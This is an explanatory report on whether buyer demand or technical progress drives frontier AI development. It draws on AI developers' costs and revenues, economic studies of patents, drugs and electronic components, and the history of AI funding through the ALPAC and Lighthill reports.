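# Does Market Demand or Technical Progress Drive Frontier AI Development?

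## What it would mean for demand or technology to drive AI progress

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given date. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), and Google (Gemini). Capability means what a model can do, measured by the difficulty and range of the tasks it completes. It has risen with each generation, and so has the cost of building the models. Economists have two long-standing explanations for why companies keep spending like this. Under demand pull, companies innovate to meet demand from buyers who will pay now or are expected to pay later. Under technology push, innovation follows what science and engineering make possible, whether or not buyers have asked for it. Which explanation fits AI matters in practice because, if customers' money drives the frontier, progress could slow when customers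 are content with the models they already have.

### Building a model and running it

Training is the computation that produces a model. Over weeks or months, chips process huge quantities of text, code and other data and adjust the model's parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, to improve its predictions. Inference, also called serving, is the computation that runs the finished model for its users. Both need compute, a term for both processing work and the chips that do it. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes the first stage of training as a large, infrequent capital cost, which a developer pays once per model generation, and inference as a running cost that recurs billions of times. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many developers now use inference-time scaling, where a model does more computation per answer to get a better one, so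 some capability now comes from inference as well as training.

Developers spend so much on training because of scaling laws. A scaling law is a measured relationship between a model's quality and its size, data and training compute. In the usual form, prediction error falls as a power of compute, so each further step of improvement takes a multiple of the previous budget. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites estimates by the research institute Epoch AI that the hardware and energy cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. On that trend, a single large run will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. A scenario model in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) assumes a starting cost of $1.5 billion in 2026.

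Developers run many experiments before the final training run, and those experiments make up more of the expense. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that experiments took most of OpenAI's compute in 2024. R&D compute includes both, along with the compute a developer uses to run its models for its own purposes, but not the compute it uses to serve customers.

No scaling law relates a model's quality to the revenue it earns. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Merrill, 2026) treats it as established that scaling up improves models, but unclear how much revenue the improvement brings. The paper assumes that each buyer has a quality threshold and pays nothing for an LLM below it.

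AI developers earn most of their revenue from usage fees and subscriptions. In 2025 Anthropic took about $3.8 billion from customers who paid by use and $789 million from subscribers, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Models process input and output as tokens, small pieces of text or code that are often shorter than a word, and developers usually bill by the token. In July 2026 OpenAI set the price of its cheap model GPT-5.6 Luna at $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, and the price of the more expensive GPT-5.6 Terra at $2 and $12, according to OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026). Cloud companies also resell the models. Amazon and Google handled 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales and, by Reuters' calculation, kept about 16 cents of each dollar.

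### The loop that joins the two explanations

The standard definitions of demand pull and technology push can overlap more than their names suggest. *Demand-pull, technology-push, and the direction of technological change* (Hötte, 2023) defines demand pull as inventors adapting their research to the market potential they perceive, and technology push as breakthroughs that make new products possible. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) counts as demand both the needs buyers already have and those producers only anticipate. Under both papers' definitions of demand, it can drive development before a market exists.

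In AI the two forces feed each other in a loop:

1. A developer expects revenue from a model it has not built, and on the strength of that expectation it raises money from investors, lenders or cloud partners.
2. With the money it hires researchers and buys or rents compute. Hardware makes up roughly half to two-thirds of development cost and research staff a quarter to a half, according to *Sovereign by necessity?*. The sums are lumpy: Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion.
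3. The researchers and the chips produce a more capable model. Scaling laws give the developer a fair idea beforehand of how far prediction error will fall, and a much vaguer idea of what the model will turn out to be good for.
4. Customers use the model for the jobs they had in mind, and then for jobs nobody had asked for. OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a research preview, and its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, writes that people took it up on a scale "that no one predicted". In *The Work Now Within Reach* (2026), Friar adds that outside developers build applications on the company's models "for needs we would not have identified ourselves".
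5. Revenue from both kinds of use helps to pay for the next model. It also raises everybody's expectations, which may matter more, and the developer is back at the first step with a larger figure in mind.

Friar calls this a flywheel and gives figures for it. OpenAI's compute grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, while its annualized revenue grew from $2 billion to $6 billion to more than $20 billion. She concludes that sales would have grown faster with more compute. She may be right, but the figures are almost no evidence about whether compute or sales leads, because both would also have roughly tripled each year if sales had paid for the compute or if better models had driven both.

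Demand and technical progress can each drive the other, so it helps to ask which one's failure would stop frontier spending. On the demand-pull view, spending would stop once buyers lost interest, even if every scaling law still held. On the technology-push view, spending would continue through weak demand as long as research kept producing advances, and would stop if research stalled, even if demand were strong.

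### Current demand, expected demand and investor belief

Arguments about whether demand drives AI often go wrong because people use the one word for three things.

Current demand is what today's customers pay. For Anthropic in 2025 it came to nearly $4.6 billion.

Expected demand is what developers think future customers will pay. By early 2026, Anthropic had made long-term computing commitments of more than $417 billion, according to Reuters, about ninety times its revenue the year before. It would not need commitments of that size to serve its existing customers alone. Part of the reason for them is that Anthropic has to book much of its capacity years ahead, before it knows how much its customers will use, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*.

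Investor belief is what investors think about both demand and technical progress. A developer that loses money needs investors to believe its forecast, and they can stop believing it while sales are still growing. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) point out in *Can AI companies become profitable?* that AI models don't need to make a profit today as long as companies can convince investors that they will later. They cite Uber as a precedent, which ran up a deficit of $32.5 billion over 14 years before its first profitable year.

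Expected demand is the difficult case, because a laboratory whose staff simply want to build the most capable model possible will still predict future customers to raise money from investors. If every such prediction counts as demand, no evidence could show that demand pull is wrong. The claim can be tested only if expectations respond to what buyers do, so that a developer with disappointing sales plans a smaller model next time. There are signs that expectations rise when demand grows. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* describes Anthropic as securing more compute because demand for its models was growing rapidly. It is harder to observe during a boom whether expectations also fall when sales disappoint.

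### An invented model, from training to break-even

Take a made-up model called Heron. Its developer spends $1 billion on the final training run and $2 billion on the experiments and salaries that lead up to it. It charges an average of $5 per million tokens, which is what Terra's list prices come to for a customer with seven input tokens to every three output tokens. Serving a million tokens costs $2. The other $3 is gross profit: revenue minus the cost of serving customers, before research and training costs. With a development cost $F$, a price $p$ and a serving cost $c$, the break-even volume is

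$$N = \frac{F}{p - c} = \frac{\$3\ \text{billion}}{\$3\ \text{per million tokens}} = 1\ \text{quadrillion tokens},$$

or a million billion, which brings in $5 billion of revenue. The volume is large but realistic. OpenAI has reported more than 15 billion tokens a minute through its API, the connection by which other companies' software calls its models, and that makes about 650 trillion a month.

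Before training starts, the developer asks its customers what they would do with Heron. Their answers add up to 50 trillion tokens a month, at which rate Heron would take twenty months to break even. The developer expects a rival to overtake Heron after twelve months, when it would have recovered $1.8 billion of its $3 billion investment. It builds Heron anyway, because customers found uses for every earlier model that no survey had identified, and its investors accept the argument. After the launch, accountants discover that Heron can reconcile a year of ledgers overnight. Unforeseen uses like this one add another 50 trillion tokens a month, so Heron breaks even in month ten and earns a gross profit of $3.6 billion over the year.

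If the decision had depended on current demand, Heron would not have got past the planning stage. It went ahead because of expected demand, but that expectation rested on a technical judgement that a more capable model would again turn out to be useful for something. Believers in demand pull and believers in technology push could therefore both cite Heron as support.

Small changes in these assumptions could keep the developer from recovering its costs. If the rival comes early, Heron might have only a few months at full volume. Sevilla and colleagues put GPT-5's life as OpenAI's flagship at only four months, and in that time Heron would earn back $1.2 billion. That risk gives the developer a reason to start on a successor at once, whatever customers think of the current model. If buyers instead drift towards cheaper models and the developer halves its price to keep them, serving costs stay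 the same, so gross profit per million tokens drops from $3 to 50 cents. The break-even volume then rises sixfold, to 6 quadrillion tokens.

### Rate and direction

Demand could determine the rate of progress (how fast capabilities improve) or its direction (which capabilities improve) without determining both. Suppose Heron's developer would have spent its $3 billion regardless of demand, but trained the model mostly on software tasks because programmers pay well. Demand then determined the direction but not the rate. Demand can also increase the rate without determining the direction, as when revenue from chat subscriptions funds more research on mathematics that few subscribers will ever need.

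In practice, the effects of demand and technology are hard to measure separately, because any index of capability gives some tasks more weight than others. If developers shift towards work that earns money, such as coding, progress will appear to speed up on an index made up mostly of coding problems and may appear to slow down on one made up mostly of poetry.

### Timing, allocation and shocks

Three tests can help to tell the explanations apart.

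The timing test checks whether spending came before revenue. If current demand drives progress, sales should rise first and research budgets afterwards. If technology drives it, a technical result should come first, then spending, then revenue. Hötte applied the same logic to American manufacturing, checking whether growth in an industry's market preceded or followed its patents. For AI, spending should be compared with revenue on the day the compute contract was signed, because developers can buy capacity long before they use it. Anthropic links its revenue per dollar of compute in mid-2026 to capacity it had bought 12 to 18 months earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Spending that runs ahead of sales rules out only current demand. It is equally consistent with technology push and expected demand, and telling them apart requires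 finding out whether a sales report or an experiment changed the developer's mind.

The allocation test concerns how a developer divides its compute between customers and research. A developer led by its present customers should serve them first and do research with what remains, while one led by technical opportunity should give research the larger share even if customers have to wait. The test is strongest when compute is scarce, because chips used for experiments could otherwise be earning money. Anthropic says that demand exceeds the compute it has, yet Tom's Hardware reports that serving customers took less than a third of its compute bill in the first half of 2026. That seems to count against current demand as the driver. Expected demand could still explain it, since research is how a company makes next year's product, so the purpose of the research also matters. Work on cheaper serving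 or on features that customers have requested suggests that demand is the driver, while work on capabilities without an identifiable buyer suggests that technical opportunity is.

The shock test looks at what happens when buyers turn to cheaper models, either through model routing, which sends each task to the cheapest model able to do it, or by adopting open-weight models, whose published parameters let anyone with the hardware run them. Demand pull implies that frontier spending should then fall, as Heron's sixfold break-even volume suggests. Technology push implies that spending should continue as long as research delivers and somebody will finance it. This is probably the most informative of the tests, because a lasting turn to cheaper models ought to lower expected demand as well as current demand. Defenders of demand pull could then no longer explain away a contrary result by pointing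 to expected demand, as they can in the other two tests. The test is slow, however, because a developer that signed for its data centres years ago will go on paying for them after its buyers have left. Spending that holds up for a few quarters is therefore weak evidence for either side, and commitments signed after the buyers turned are better evidence.

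## What economists found in earlier technologies

Economists have argued about demand pull and technology push since the 1960s, using evidence from paper mills, medicines and electronic components. The evidence gives some idea of how strongly research responds to a growing market, and when improvement stops because buyers won't pay for more.

### Patents that followed investment

In the early 1960s most writers on invention attributed it to advances in science. The economist Jacob Schmookler argued in *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966) that demand was the main influence on how much people invented and what they invented. He assumed that many people are able to invent and that they do so where it is profitable. A larger market would then attract more invention, partly because a successful invention earns more there. More people also work in a larger market, so an inventive person is more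 likely to come across a problem that needs solving.

Schmookler's main test used patents on capital goods, the machines and equipment that industries buy to make other things. He sorted the patents by the industry that would use the machine and compared the count with that industry's investment. *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention* (Scherer, 1982) reports the results. Across up to 23 industries and several periods between 1936 and 1950, differences in investment accounted for 85% to 92% of the differences in patents. The relationship was close to proportional, so an industry that invested twice as much attracted about twice as many patents. The fit was best when Schmookler compared investment with patent applications two years later, which is the order demand pull predicts.

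Schmookler thought science mattered too. When he sorted a different set of patents by the industry that produced the invention, sales accounted for only about 43% of the differences between industries. He attributed this to firms in chemicals, electronics and machinery having more science to draw on, which let them produce more inventions per dollar of sales. On his account, a chemical company was good at inventing because of its knowledge, but it worked on the problems of textile mills because the textile industry was large.

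Schmookler's small sample of industries leaned towards old trades such as clothing, timber and paper, and covered only 6% to 8% of American patents. Scherer therefore repeated the test on 15,112 patents that 443 large US corporations received in 1976 and 1977. Four students with technical training read every patent and identified which of 245 industries would use it. Scherer still found an effect of demand, but it was weaker. Investment accounted for 54% of the variation in capital goods patents, and in the logarithmic version of the test, 10% more investment was associated with about 7% more patents. The using industry's purchases accounted for only 15% of the variation in patents on industrial materials. Scherer remarked that Schmookler had evidently chosen the class of inventions that best suited his theory.

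These tests have another weakness that a larger sample can't fix. A good new machine is itself a reason to invest, so patents and investment could rise together even if the inventions prompted the investment. Timing offers only limited evidence of which came first. In Scherer's data, patents matched investment best in roughly the year when the inventions were made, with no lag. He thought this could be chance, or that corporate inventors had anticipated the demand.

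### Needs, trajectories and feedback

By the late 1970s a number of studies of individual firms had concluded that market demand was the dominant influence on innovation, and people often cited them in debates about government policy. Mowery and Rosenberg (1979), in *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, reviewed these studies and objected to their notion of demand. Many had treated an innovation as demand-led if it met a need, which almost every successful product does. People wanted to cross oceans faster for centuries before anyone could build an aeroplane, so that desire can't explain why aeroplanes arrived when they did.

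Economists define demand more narrowly, as how much of a product people will buy at each price. To show demand pull, a researcher has to show that innovation followed a rise in the number of buyers or in what they were willing to pay. Rising sales are not enough, because technology can also drive the market: an invention that halves the cost of a product will raise its sales even if what buyers want has not changed. This argument does not establish technology push. Mowery and Rosenberg thought that innovation needed both a market and a technical base, and that the studies had failed to show that the market mattered more.

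Giovanni Dosi, an Italian economist, gave an influential account of the technical side in 1982. He argued that engineers in a field share a technological paradigm, an idea of which problems matter and which methods will solve them. Within a paradigm they follow a trajectory, a series of improvements in which they learn from each step what to try next. Makers of petrol engines, for example, knew for decades that they wanted more power from less fuel, and roughly where to look for it. Dosi thought demand helped select among the possibilities and encouraged progress along a trajectory. He did not think it could explain where a new paradigm came from, since buyers can hardly ask for something nobody has conceived of. Scaling up language models looks like a trajectory, because developers know that the next step is more compute and more data before they know who will buy the result.

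Stephen Kline and Nathan Rosenberg's chain-linked model of 1986 combined market demand and technical progress. They were arguing against the view that innovation moves in order from research to development, production and sales. In their model, an innovation usually starts with a design for a market that somebody thinks exists, then goes through testing, redesign, production and sale. People return to earlier stages when they run into problems or learn from customers' experience. Engineers start with existing knowledge and turn to research when that knowledge runs out, which can happen at any stage. AI's loop of revenue, compute and capability is a process of this kind that also involves investors.

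Feedback makes the model realistic but hard to test, because demand and technical progress each partly result from the other. Studies from the period disagreed. Hötte's review of the earlier literature describes a study of the chemical industry by Walsh (1984), in which breakthroughs created markets, and those markets then created demand for smaller improvements. Jaffe (1988) could not separate the effects of technology push and demand pull on productivity growth. Geroski and Walters (1995) found that manufacturing output affected innovation but not the reverse. Chidamber and Kon (1993), in *A Research Retrospective of Innovation Inception and Success*, judged the empirical studies inconclusive as a whole.

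### Drugs for an ageing population

To test whether demand drives innovation, economists needed a change in demand that new technology could not have caused. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, found one in the ageing of the American population. They worked out how much people of each age used each category of drug, held that age profile fixed, and calculated each category's potential market in each period from changes in population and income alone. As the baby boomers aged, the potential market expanded for drugs that middle-aged people take and shrank for drugs that young people take.

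Acemoglu and Linn then counted the drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved between 1970 and 2000. A 1% increase in potential market size led to about 6% more new drugs. Many of these were generics, which are copies of drugs whose patents have expired, but the number of non-generic drugs also rose, by about 4%. For new molecular entities, whose active ingredients nobody had sold in the United States before, the increase was 4% to 6%. The results generally held when they allowed for supply-side changes, including advances in biotechnology.

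The theory behind the study is useful because it has demand and technology in the same equation. Suppose that one dollar of research on drug category $j$ produces innovations at a rate $\delta_j$, and that the firm with the best drug in the category earns a yearly profit $\pi_j$, which grows in proportion to the market. Its position is worth $V_j$. Firms keep entering the research race until a dollar of research is worth exactly a dollar, so $\delta_j V_j = 1$. The owner of the best drug needs a return of $r$, the interest rate, on that value. It gets the profit, but it loses everything when the next innovation arrives, which happens at rate $n_j$. So $rV_j = \pi_j - n_jV_j$, and putting the two conditions together gives

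$$n_j = \delta_j\,\pi_j - r,$$

or zero if the right-hand side is negative. Take some invented numbers. If an innovation costs $1 billion of research on average, the best drug earns $250 million a year and the interest rate is 5%, new drugs arrive at a rate of 0.2 a year, or one every five years. Doubling the market raises the rate to 0.45. So does doubling the productivity of research, because the two are multiplied together. And if either is low enough, nobody does any research in that category, however favourable the other is. Acemoglu and Linn accordingly treat it as an empirical question whether differences in market size or differences in scientific opportunity explain more of what firms work on.

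Drugs typically take 10 to 15 years to get from research to approval, yet Acemoglu and Linn found that approvals of non-generic drugs rose along with the current market. Approvals of new molecular entities followed both the current market and the market five years later. They conclude that research responds to changes in demand 10 to 20 years before they happen. This is good evidence that expected demand can influence research as well as persuade investors. But demographic change is unusually easy to predict. A drug company in 1980 could count the 30-year-olds who would be 50 in 2000, while nobody has a similar way to count an AI model's future users.

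A later study, *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation* (Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues, 2015), found a much weaker effect using worldwide sales data from 1997 to 2007. A good new drug creates sales of its own, which makes sales a risky measure of demand, so the researchers used only the part of the variation in sales that they could trace to deaths from the relevant diseases and to national income. In their preferred estimate, a 1% larger market leads to 0.23% more new drugs, an elasticity of 0.23. At that rate, doubling the market leads to only about 17% more new drugs. Each additional drug requires $2.5 billion of additional revenue. The researchers consider this plausible because other estimates put the cost of developing a drug at $800 million to $1 billion, and manufacture and distribution take about half of the revenue.

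Much of the roughly twentyfold gap between 0.23 and the 4% to 6% effect comes from the definition of the market. Acemoglu and Linn measure the potential market, which changes only with population and incomes. Using other data, they found that a 1% increase in the potential market went with about a 4% increase in actual sales. Their effect therefore amounts to about 1% to 1.5% more innovation for each 1% increase in actual sales.

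That still leaves a factor of four or more, and Dubois and colleagues give several possible reasons for elasticities well below one. A growing market attracts competitors, who reduce profit margins, so each additional drug requires a larger increase in sales. Firms may also use up the best ideas first, which makes the next drug more expensive to find. Acemoglu and Linn's main estimates are for the American market, where margins may be higher than elsewhere.

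Estimates also depend on what researchers count as innovation. Blume-Kohout and Sood found that when Medicare, the US insurance scheme for the elderly, began to cover prescription drugs, each 1% increase in market size brought 2.8% more early-stage clinical trials. The number of new drugs may rise by a smaller percentage, because the additional trials may fail more often. Similarly, a larger market for AI could fund many more experiments, with a smaller yield from each.

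If the market halved, an elasticity of 1 would halve the flow of new drugs, while an elasticity of 0.23 would reduce it by about 15%. Current sales can also affect research. If raising money from investors costs a company more than using its own, higher sales will lead it to do more research even when its prospects are unchanged. Dubois and colleagues note that this effect is hard to separate from the attraction of future sales, because current sales are often the best guide to future ones.

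These drug studies are better evidence about the direction of progress than about its rate. They compare categories of disease, and an ageing population can move chemists from acne to heart disease without increasing their number. Research could therefore respond strongly to differences in market size between diseases even if the total amount of research depends mainly on science, public money or the supply of researchers. Schmookler's comparison of industries has the same limitation.

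### Tests across many industries

Drug companies can aim their research at a particular disease, which may make their industry unusually responsive to demand. Hötte studied 307 American manufacturing industries at five-year intervals between 1977 and 2012 and got a different answer. She linked the industries in two networks, one showing which industries buy from which and the other showing which industries' patents cite which. She used these to test whether growth among an industry's customers led it to innovate, and whether invention among its suppliers led it to innovate and grow.

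She found support for technology push. Industries innovated more after the industries whose patents they drew on had innovated, and their sales grew faster when their position in the patent network improved. An industry's own patent count did not predict its growth, so its connection to useful knowledge elsewhere mattered more. She found no support for the idea that demand drove growth or innovation, but it did influence the kind of change, since industries that became more important as suppliers tended to employ more people and use less capital. The results were strongest after 2000.

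Hötte lists four limitations, including that patents are a poor record of how technology spreads and that the drivers of change differ between firms and between young and mature industries. Like any test of timing, hers can also make expected demand look like technology push, and the drug results suggest that companies plan far enough ahead for this to matter. Her study is therefore fairly strong evidence against current demand as the main driver in manufacturing, but much weaker evidence against expected demand.

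M'Hamdi and Jeong instead checked whether the state of a market helps forecast the next technical advance. They assembled 1,739,040 product records from the catalogues of DigiKey and Mouser, two distributors of electronic components, and used them to define 204 capabilities, such as the clock speed of a memory chip. The frontier of a capability was the level that only the best 1% of a year's products reached, or the highest such level so far. They counted a rise in the frontier of more than about 26% as an advance.

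M'Hamdi and Jeong's simpler forecasting model had four inputs, all about the frontier's own history, such as the time since its last advance. The other model added twenty indicators of the product market, covering competition between manufacturers, the number of products and the movement of ordinary products towards the frontier. For each year from 2005 to 2023, they trained both models on earlier years and used them to forecast that year's advances. They scored the forecasts by AUC, which is the chance that a model ranks a capability that is about to advance above one that isn't. Random guessing would score 0.5.

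The market indicators made the forecasts worse. They lowered the score in 15 of the 19 years, by an average of 0.042 across all years (95% interval 0.015 to 0.074). They also made the model overconfident. When it predicted a 30% to 40% chance of an advance, one happened only 10% of the time. Without the two worst years, the average drop in score was still 0.024.

M'Hamdi and Jeong don't read this as evidence against demand pull, because they have no prices or sales data. A component that sells ten million units counts the same in their records as one that sells none. The indicators describe what manufacturers offer, and are little guide to what buyers want or how much they would pay. Their frontier also consists of products that companies had already decided to sell, so commercial judgement has influenced it from the start. There is a statistical explanation for the result too. The earliest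 forecasts were based on as few as 55 past cases, and with so little data, twenty additional inputs can easily make a model's predictions worse. The study does establish that a list of the products on sale, even a very long one, did not help predict when the best products would improve.

It also found that progress came in bursts. In a closer analysis of 29 capabilities, 78% of the episodes of substantial advance lasted a single year. The method partly explains this, because it records the frontier as a series of steps. But if the pattern is real, a year or two of little progress at the frontier is only weak evidence that buyers or engineers have reached a limit.

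### When buyers won't pay for more

In *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School described how demand for better performance can weaken while a technology keeps improving. Established companies improve a product for their best customers, often faster than most customers' needs grow. Eventually it offers more than most customers can use, which is called performance overshoot. These customers keep buying, but they stop paying extra for further improvement and start to choose by size, convenience or price. Christensen's main example was computer disk drives. Each smaller type of drive at first stored too little for the established makers' customers, so it sold to makers of smaller computers. It then improved until it stored enough for the established makers' customers too. Leading manufacturers lost their positions in this way several times. Overshoot changed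 which companies earned the money and what they competed on, but drives kept gaining capacity.

In *Demand Heterogeneity and Technology Evolution* (2001), Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal simulated how differences between buyers shape a technology's development. Each buyer needs a minimum level of performance, below which the product is useless to them, and values each improvement above that level less than the one before. Buyers differ in the minimum they need and in how much they will pay. Companies choose whether to improve performance or cut costs. At first the product is too poor for most buyers, so improving performance brings in new ones. Once the product meets most buyers' minimums, lowering the price brings in more buyers than improving performance does, and companies turn to cutting costs.

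Even after that, performance in the simulation kept rising while prices stayed about the same. Companies were now competing for satisfied buyers, who would not pay much more for a better product but would still pick it over a rival's at the same price. In this model, satisfied buyers stop progress only when a better product has to cost noticeably more.

M'Hamdi and Jeong offer a formula for how large an improvement must be before it is worth adopting. It is an illustration, which they have not fitted to data. Let $w$ be the yearly value of one unit of additional capability, $c$ the extra cost of each new part, $F$ the fixed cost of redesigning a product to use it, and $N$ the number of units over which the producer can spread that cost. The discount rate is $\rho$, and the benefit fades at a rate $g$. The smallest worthwhile improvement is then

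$$\Delta q^* = \frac{(\rho + g)\,(c + F/N)}{w}.$$

Suppose $\rho + g$ is 0.3, a unit of capability is worth $10 a year, the new part adds $2 to the cost of each product, and the redesign costs $480,000. A producer that makes 10,000 products needs an improvement of 1.5 units of capability to justify the change, while one that makes a million needs only 0.07. The same technical advance can therefore be worth adopting in a large market but not in a small one, even if buyers in both value it equally.

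The extra speed of supersonic airliners cost too much. Airliners had been getting faster for decades, and in the 1960s many people in the industry expected the next generation to fly faster than sound. Raffel (2026) writes in *When will language models be good enough?* that Boeing treated its 747 as secondary to its supersonic project, and wonders whether language models will follow a similar course. The US Congress ended funding for Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971, before a prototype had flown. Britain and France finished theirs, Concorde, which carried about 100 passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003. Only British Airways and Air France operated it as a regular part of their fleets. It burned far more fuel per passenger than a 747, and its sonic boom kept it off most routes over land. The 747 was no faster than earlier jets, but it had several times as many seats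 as Concorde and a much lower cost per seat. Boeing built more than 1,500 747s, and today's airliners fly at about the same speed.

Concorde was not quite a case of performance overshoot, because plenty of passengers would have liked to cross the Atlantic in half the time. But too few would pay the fare. The aircraft worked and two governments had pushed it into service, yet airlines didn't order a successor. Weak demand is only part of the explanation, because noise rules removed routes that might have brought in more passengers. Still, Concorde is about as clear an example as there is of a technical frontier that stopped advancing while the engineering was available.

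The semiconductor industry, which makes computer processors, by contrast ranked high in patents before it ranked high in output. In 1977–1982 it was already third among Hötte's industries by patents but not among the top ten by output. By 1997–2002 it was second by output, and in 2007–2012 it was first, with about forty times the output of the average industry. Hötte adjusts output for changes in price, and official price indexes treat a faster chip at the same price as a price cut, so part of the measured growth is the technical improvement itself. Still, buyers clearly kept buying better chips for decades.

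Most of them did so without needing the best chip available. In M'Hamdi and Jeong's detailed sample of components, a median of only 1.5% of the products on offer came within 25% of the frontier. The gap between leading and typical products widened in 179 of the full 204 capabilities. A frontier can evidently advance while most of the market stays well behind it, provided enough buyers at the top will pay. For processors, those buyers changed over time. Once office computers were fast enough for letters and spreadsheets, people who played games, edited video or ran data centres still wanted faster processors.

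Processors differed from supersonic airliners partly in price. A new generation of processors usually did more for about the same money, so buyers had little reason to refuse it even if they had no immediate use for it. A supersonic seat cost more than an ordinary one for as long as Concorde flew. Programmers also wrote software that used the additional processor speed, which gave customers a reason to want the next chip. Hardly anyone could build a new product on a shorter flight, and the time saved was worth a high fare mainly to business travellers and the rich. Processor clock speeds stopped rising in the mid-2000s because of heat, and manufacturers responded by putting several processors on each chip.

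The cost of developing a frontier AI model rises steeply with each generation, as it did for faster airliners, while customers keep finding uses that the developer had not planned, as they did for faster chips. If these precedents are a guide, frontier development would stall only if users were content with older models and buyers of the most advanced models also found that a better one cost more than its additional uses were worth to them.

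## AI research before it had paying customers, 1956 to 2022

For most of its history, AI had almost no customers, so satisfied customers could not have slowed its development. Governments paid for most of the research, and later a few rich companies and individuals did. Funders lost patience several times, and researchers call the periods of reduced funding that followed "AI winters". The reasons for each winter are evidence of what AI development depended on before it had a market.

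### Sponsors in place of customers

AI got its name from a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, which the Rockefeller Foundation supported with $7,500. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), Bell Laboratories and IBM encouraged the earliest work, but IBM soon became less interested. An internal IBM report from about 1960 argued against broad support for AI.

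Military sponsors then took over the funding of AI research. The US Air Force and the Office of Naval Research funded the first well-known AI programs, and from 1962 the Defense Department's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), paid for work on a much larger scale. One MIT project spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives. J.C.R. Licklider, who ran ARPA's computing office, thought AI would eventually improve military command and control. ARPA was therefore a kind of prospective customer, but it was patient enough that researchers could mostly ignore applications for ten to fifteen years.

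### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

Machine translation had more obvious customers than the rest of the field. The Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation wanted to read Soviet science and had funded translation research for about a decade when they asked for an independent review in October 1963. The review committee, ALPAC, put total spending at about $20 million in *Language and Machines* (1966). Hutchins, in *ALPAC* (1996), thinks it was nearer $12–13 million, because the committee's total included foreign research and probably a good deal of computer equipment.

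The committee first examined the demand for translation and found no shortage of translators. One government service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 in an average month. The US Employment Service in Washington had about 500 translators looking for work and no requests for a full-time translator. One subsidised programme did receive five times as many requests as it could meet, but ALPAC dismissed this because it considered demand for almost anything free to be insatiable. Mowery and Rosenberg later made much the same distinction between needing something and being willing to pay for it. The market was also small. The government spent about $13 million a year on translation, so even a perfect machine could not have saved it more than that.

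After ten years of work, no machine could translate general scientific text without a human editor. In one test, readers of unedited machine translations of physics papers were 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Editing improved the text but used up most of the savings. The Air Force's edited machine translations cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, while contract translators charged $33. The government's own translation service produced better work for $16 per 1,000 English words.

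Buyers' satisfaction with human translators, rather than with an earlier machine, therefore contributed to this collapse. The committee admitted that it might have taken a different view "if there were some pressing need for machine translation". A shortage of translators might have given the researchers more time. But a working machine would probably have found customers even without a shortage, because it would have been cheaper. Victor Yngve, who led MIT's translation project, told the committee that if fully automatic translation was possible at all, progress in computers would make it economical. The project collapsed mainly because the technique failed, and weak demand made the sponsors less willing to wait.

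ALPAC may also have underestimated demand. Hutchins criticises it for considering only what American scientists and agencies needed translated from Russian, and ignoring business needs. In a later history, Hutchins (2014) notes that many recipients who wanted information quickly were satisfied with the existing systems' rough output.

The report gets more of the blame than it deserves. Georgetown University's project had received no funding since 1963 and Harvard's had ended in 1964, while the University of Texas continued until 1975. Nelson (1967) reported that only a small number of American institutions still had projects. The committee also supported spending $2.5–3 million a year on the scientific study of language with computers, more than the government's average annual spending on machine translation. It applied the test of customers' needs only to research with a practical purpose.

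### The Lighthill report

The Science Research Council was the main sponsor of university research in Britain. Applications for AI grants were increasing, and researchers in Edinburgh wanted the expensive American computer that most of their US colleagues used. The Council's chairman, Brian Flowers, asked James Lighthill, a mathematician known for his work on fluids, to survey the field. According to McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, the survey was meant to help the Council decide which requests to support. Lighthill had never worked on AI and spent two months on the survey, which appeared with replies from other scientists in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

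Lighthill saw some value in automation for specific purposes and in computer models of the brain. He was much more critical of the work meant to connect the two, such as building general-purpose robots. He thought one general cause of the field's disappointing results was the combinatorial explosion. A program that chooses between ten actions at each step has ten billion possible sequences of ten steps, and 100 billion billion sequences of twenty. A computer a thousand times faster can search only three steps further. Programs that could stack blocks on a table therefore did not lead to programs that could work in a factory.

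Weak demand does not explain these failures. Lighthill wrote that there were "great economic incentives" for machines that could recognise speech or translate, but concluded that the large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech had been wholly wasted. If he was right, researchers had no working product to offer the buyers who wanted one.

But the Council had its own reasons to cut funding. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) uses Lighthill's papers to show that the Council had given him a preliminary steer, and that he had believed throughout his career that the best research was closely tied to practical problems. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) adds that the Council was worried about costs. Lighthill's survey may therefore have justified the cuts as much as it caused them. Confidence in AI among Britain's academic establishment stayed low for almost a decade. The British government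 resumed large-scale funding in the 1980s in response to competition from Japan, which had announced an ambitious programme to build intelligent computers, rather than to demand from customers.

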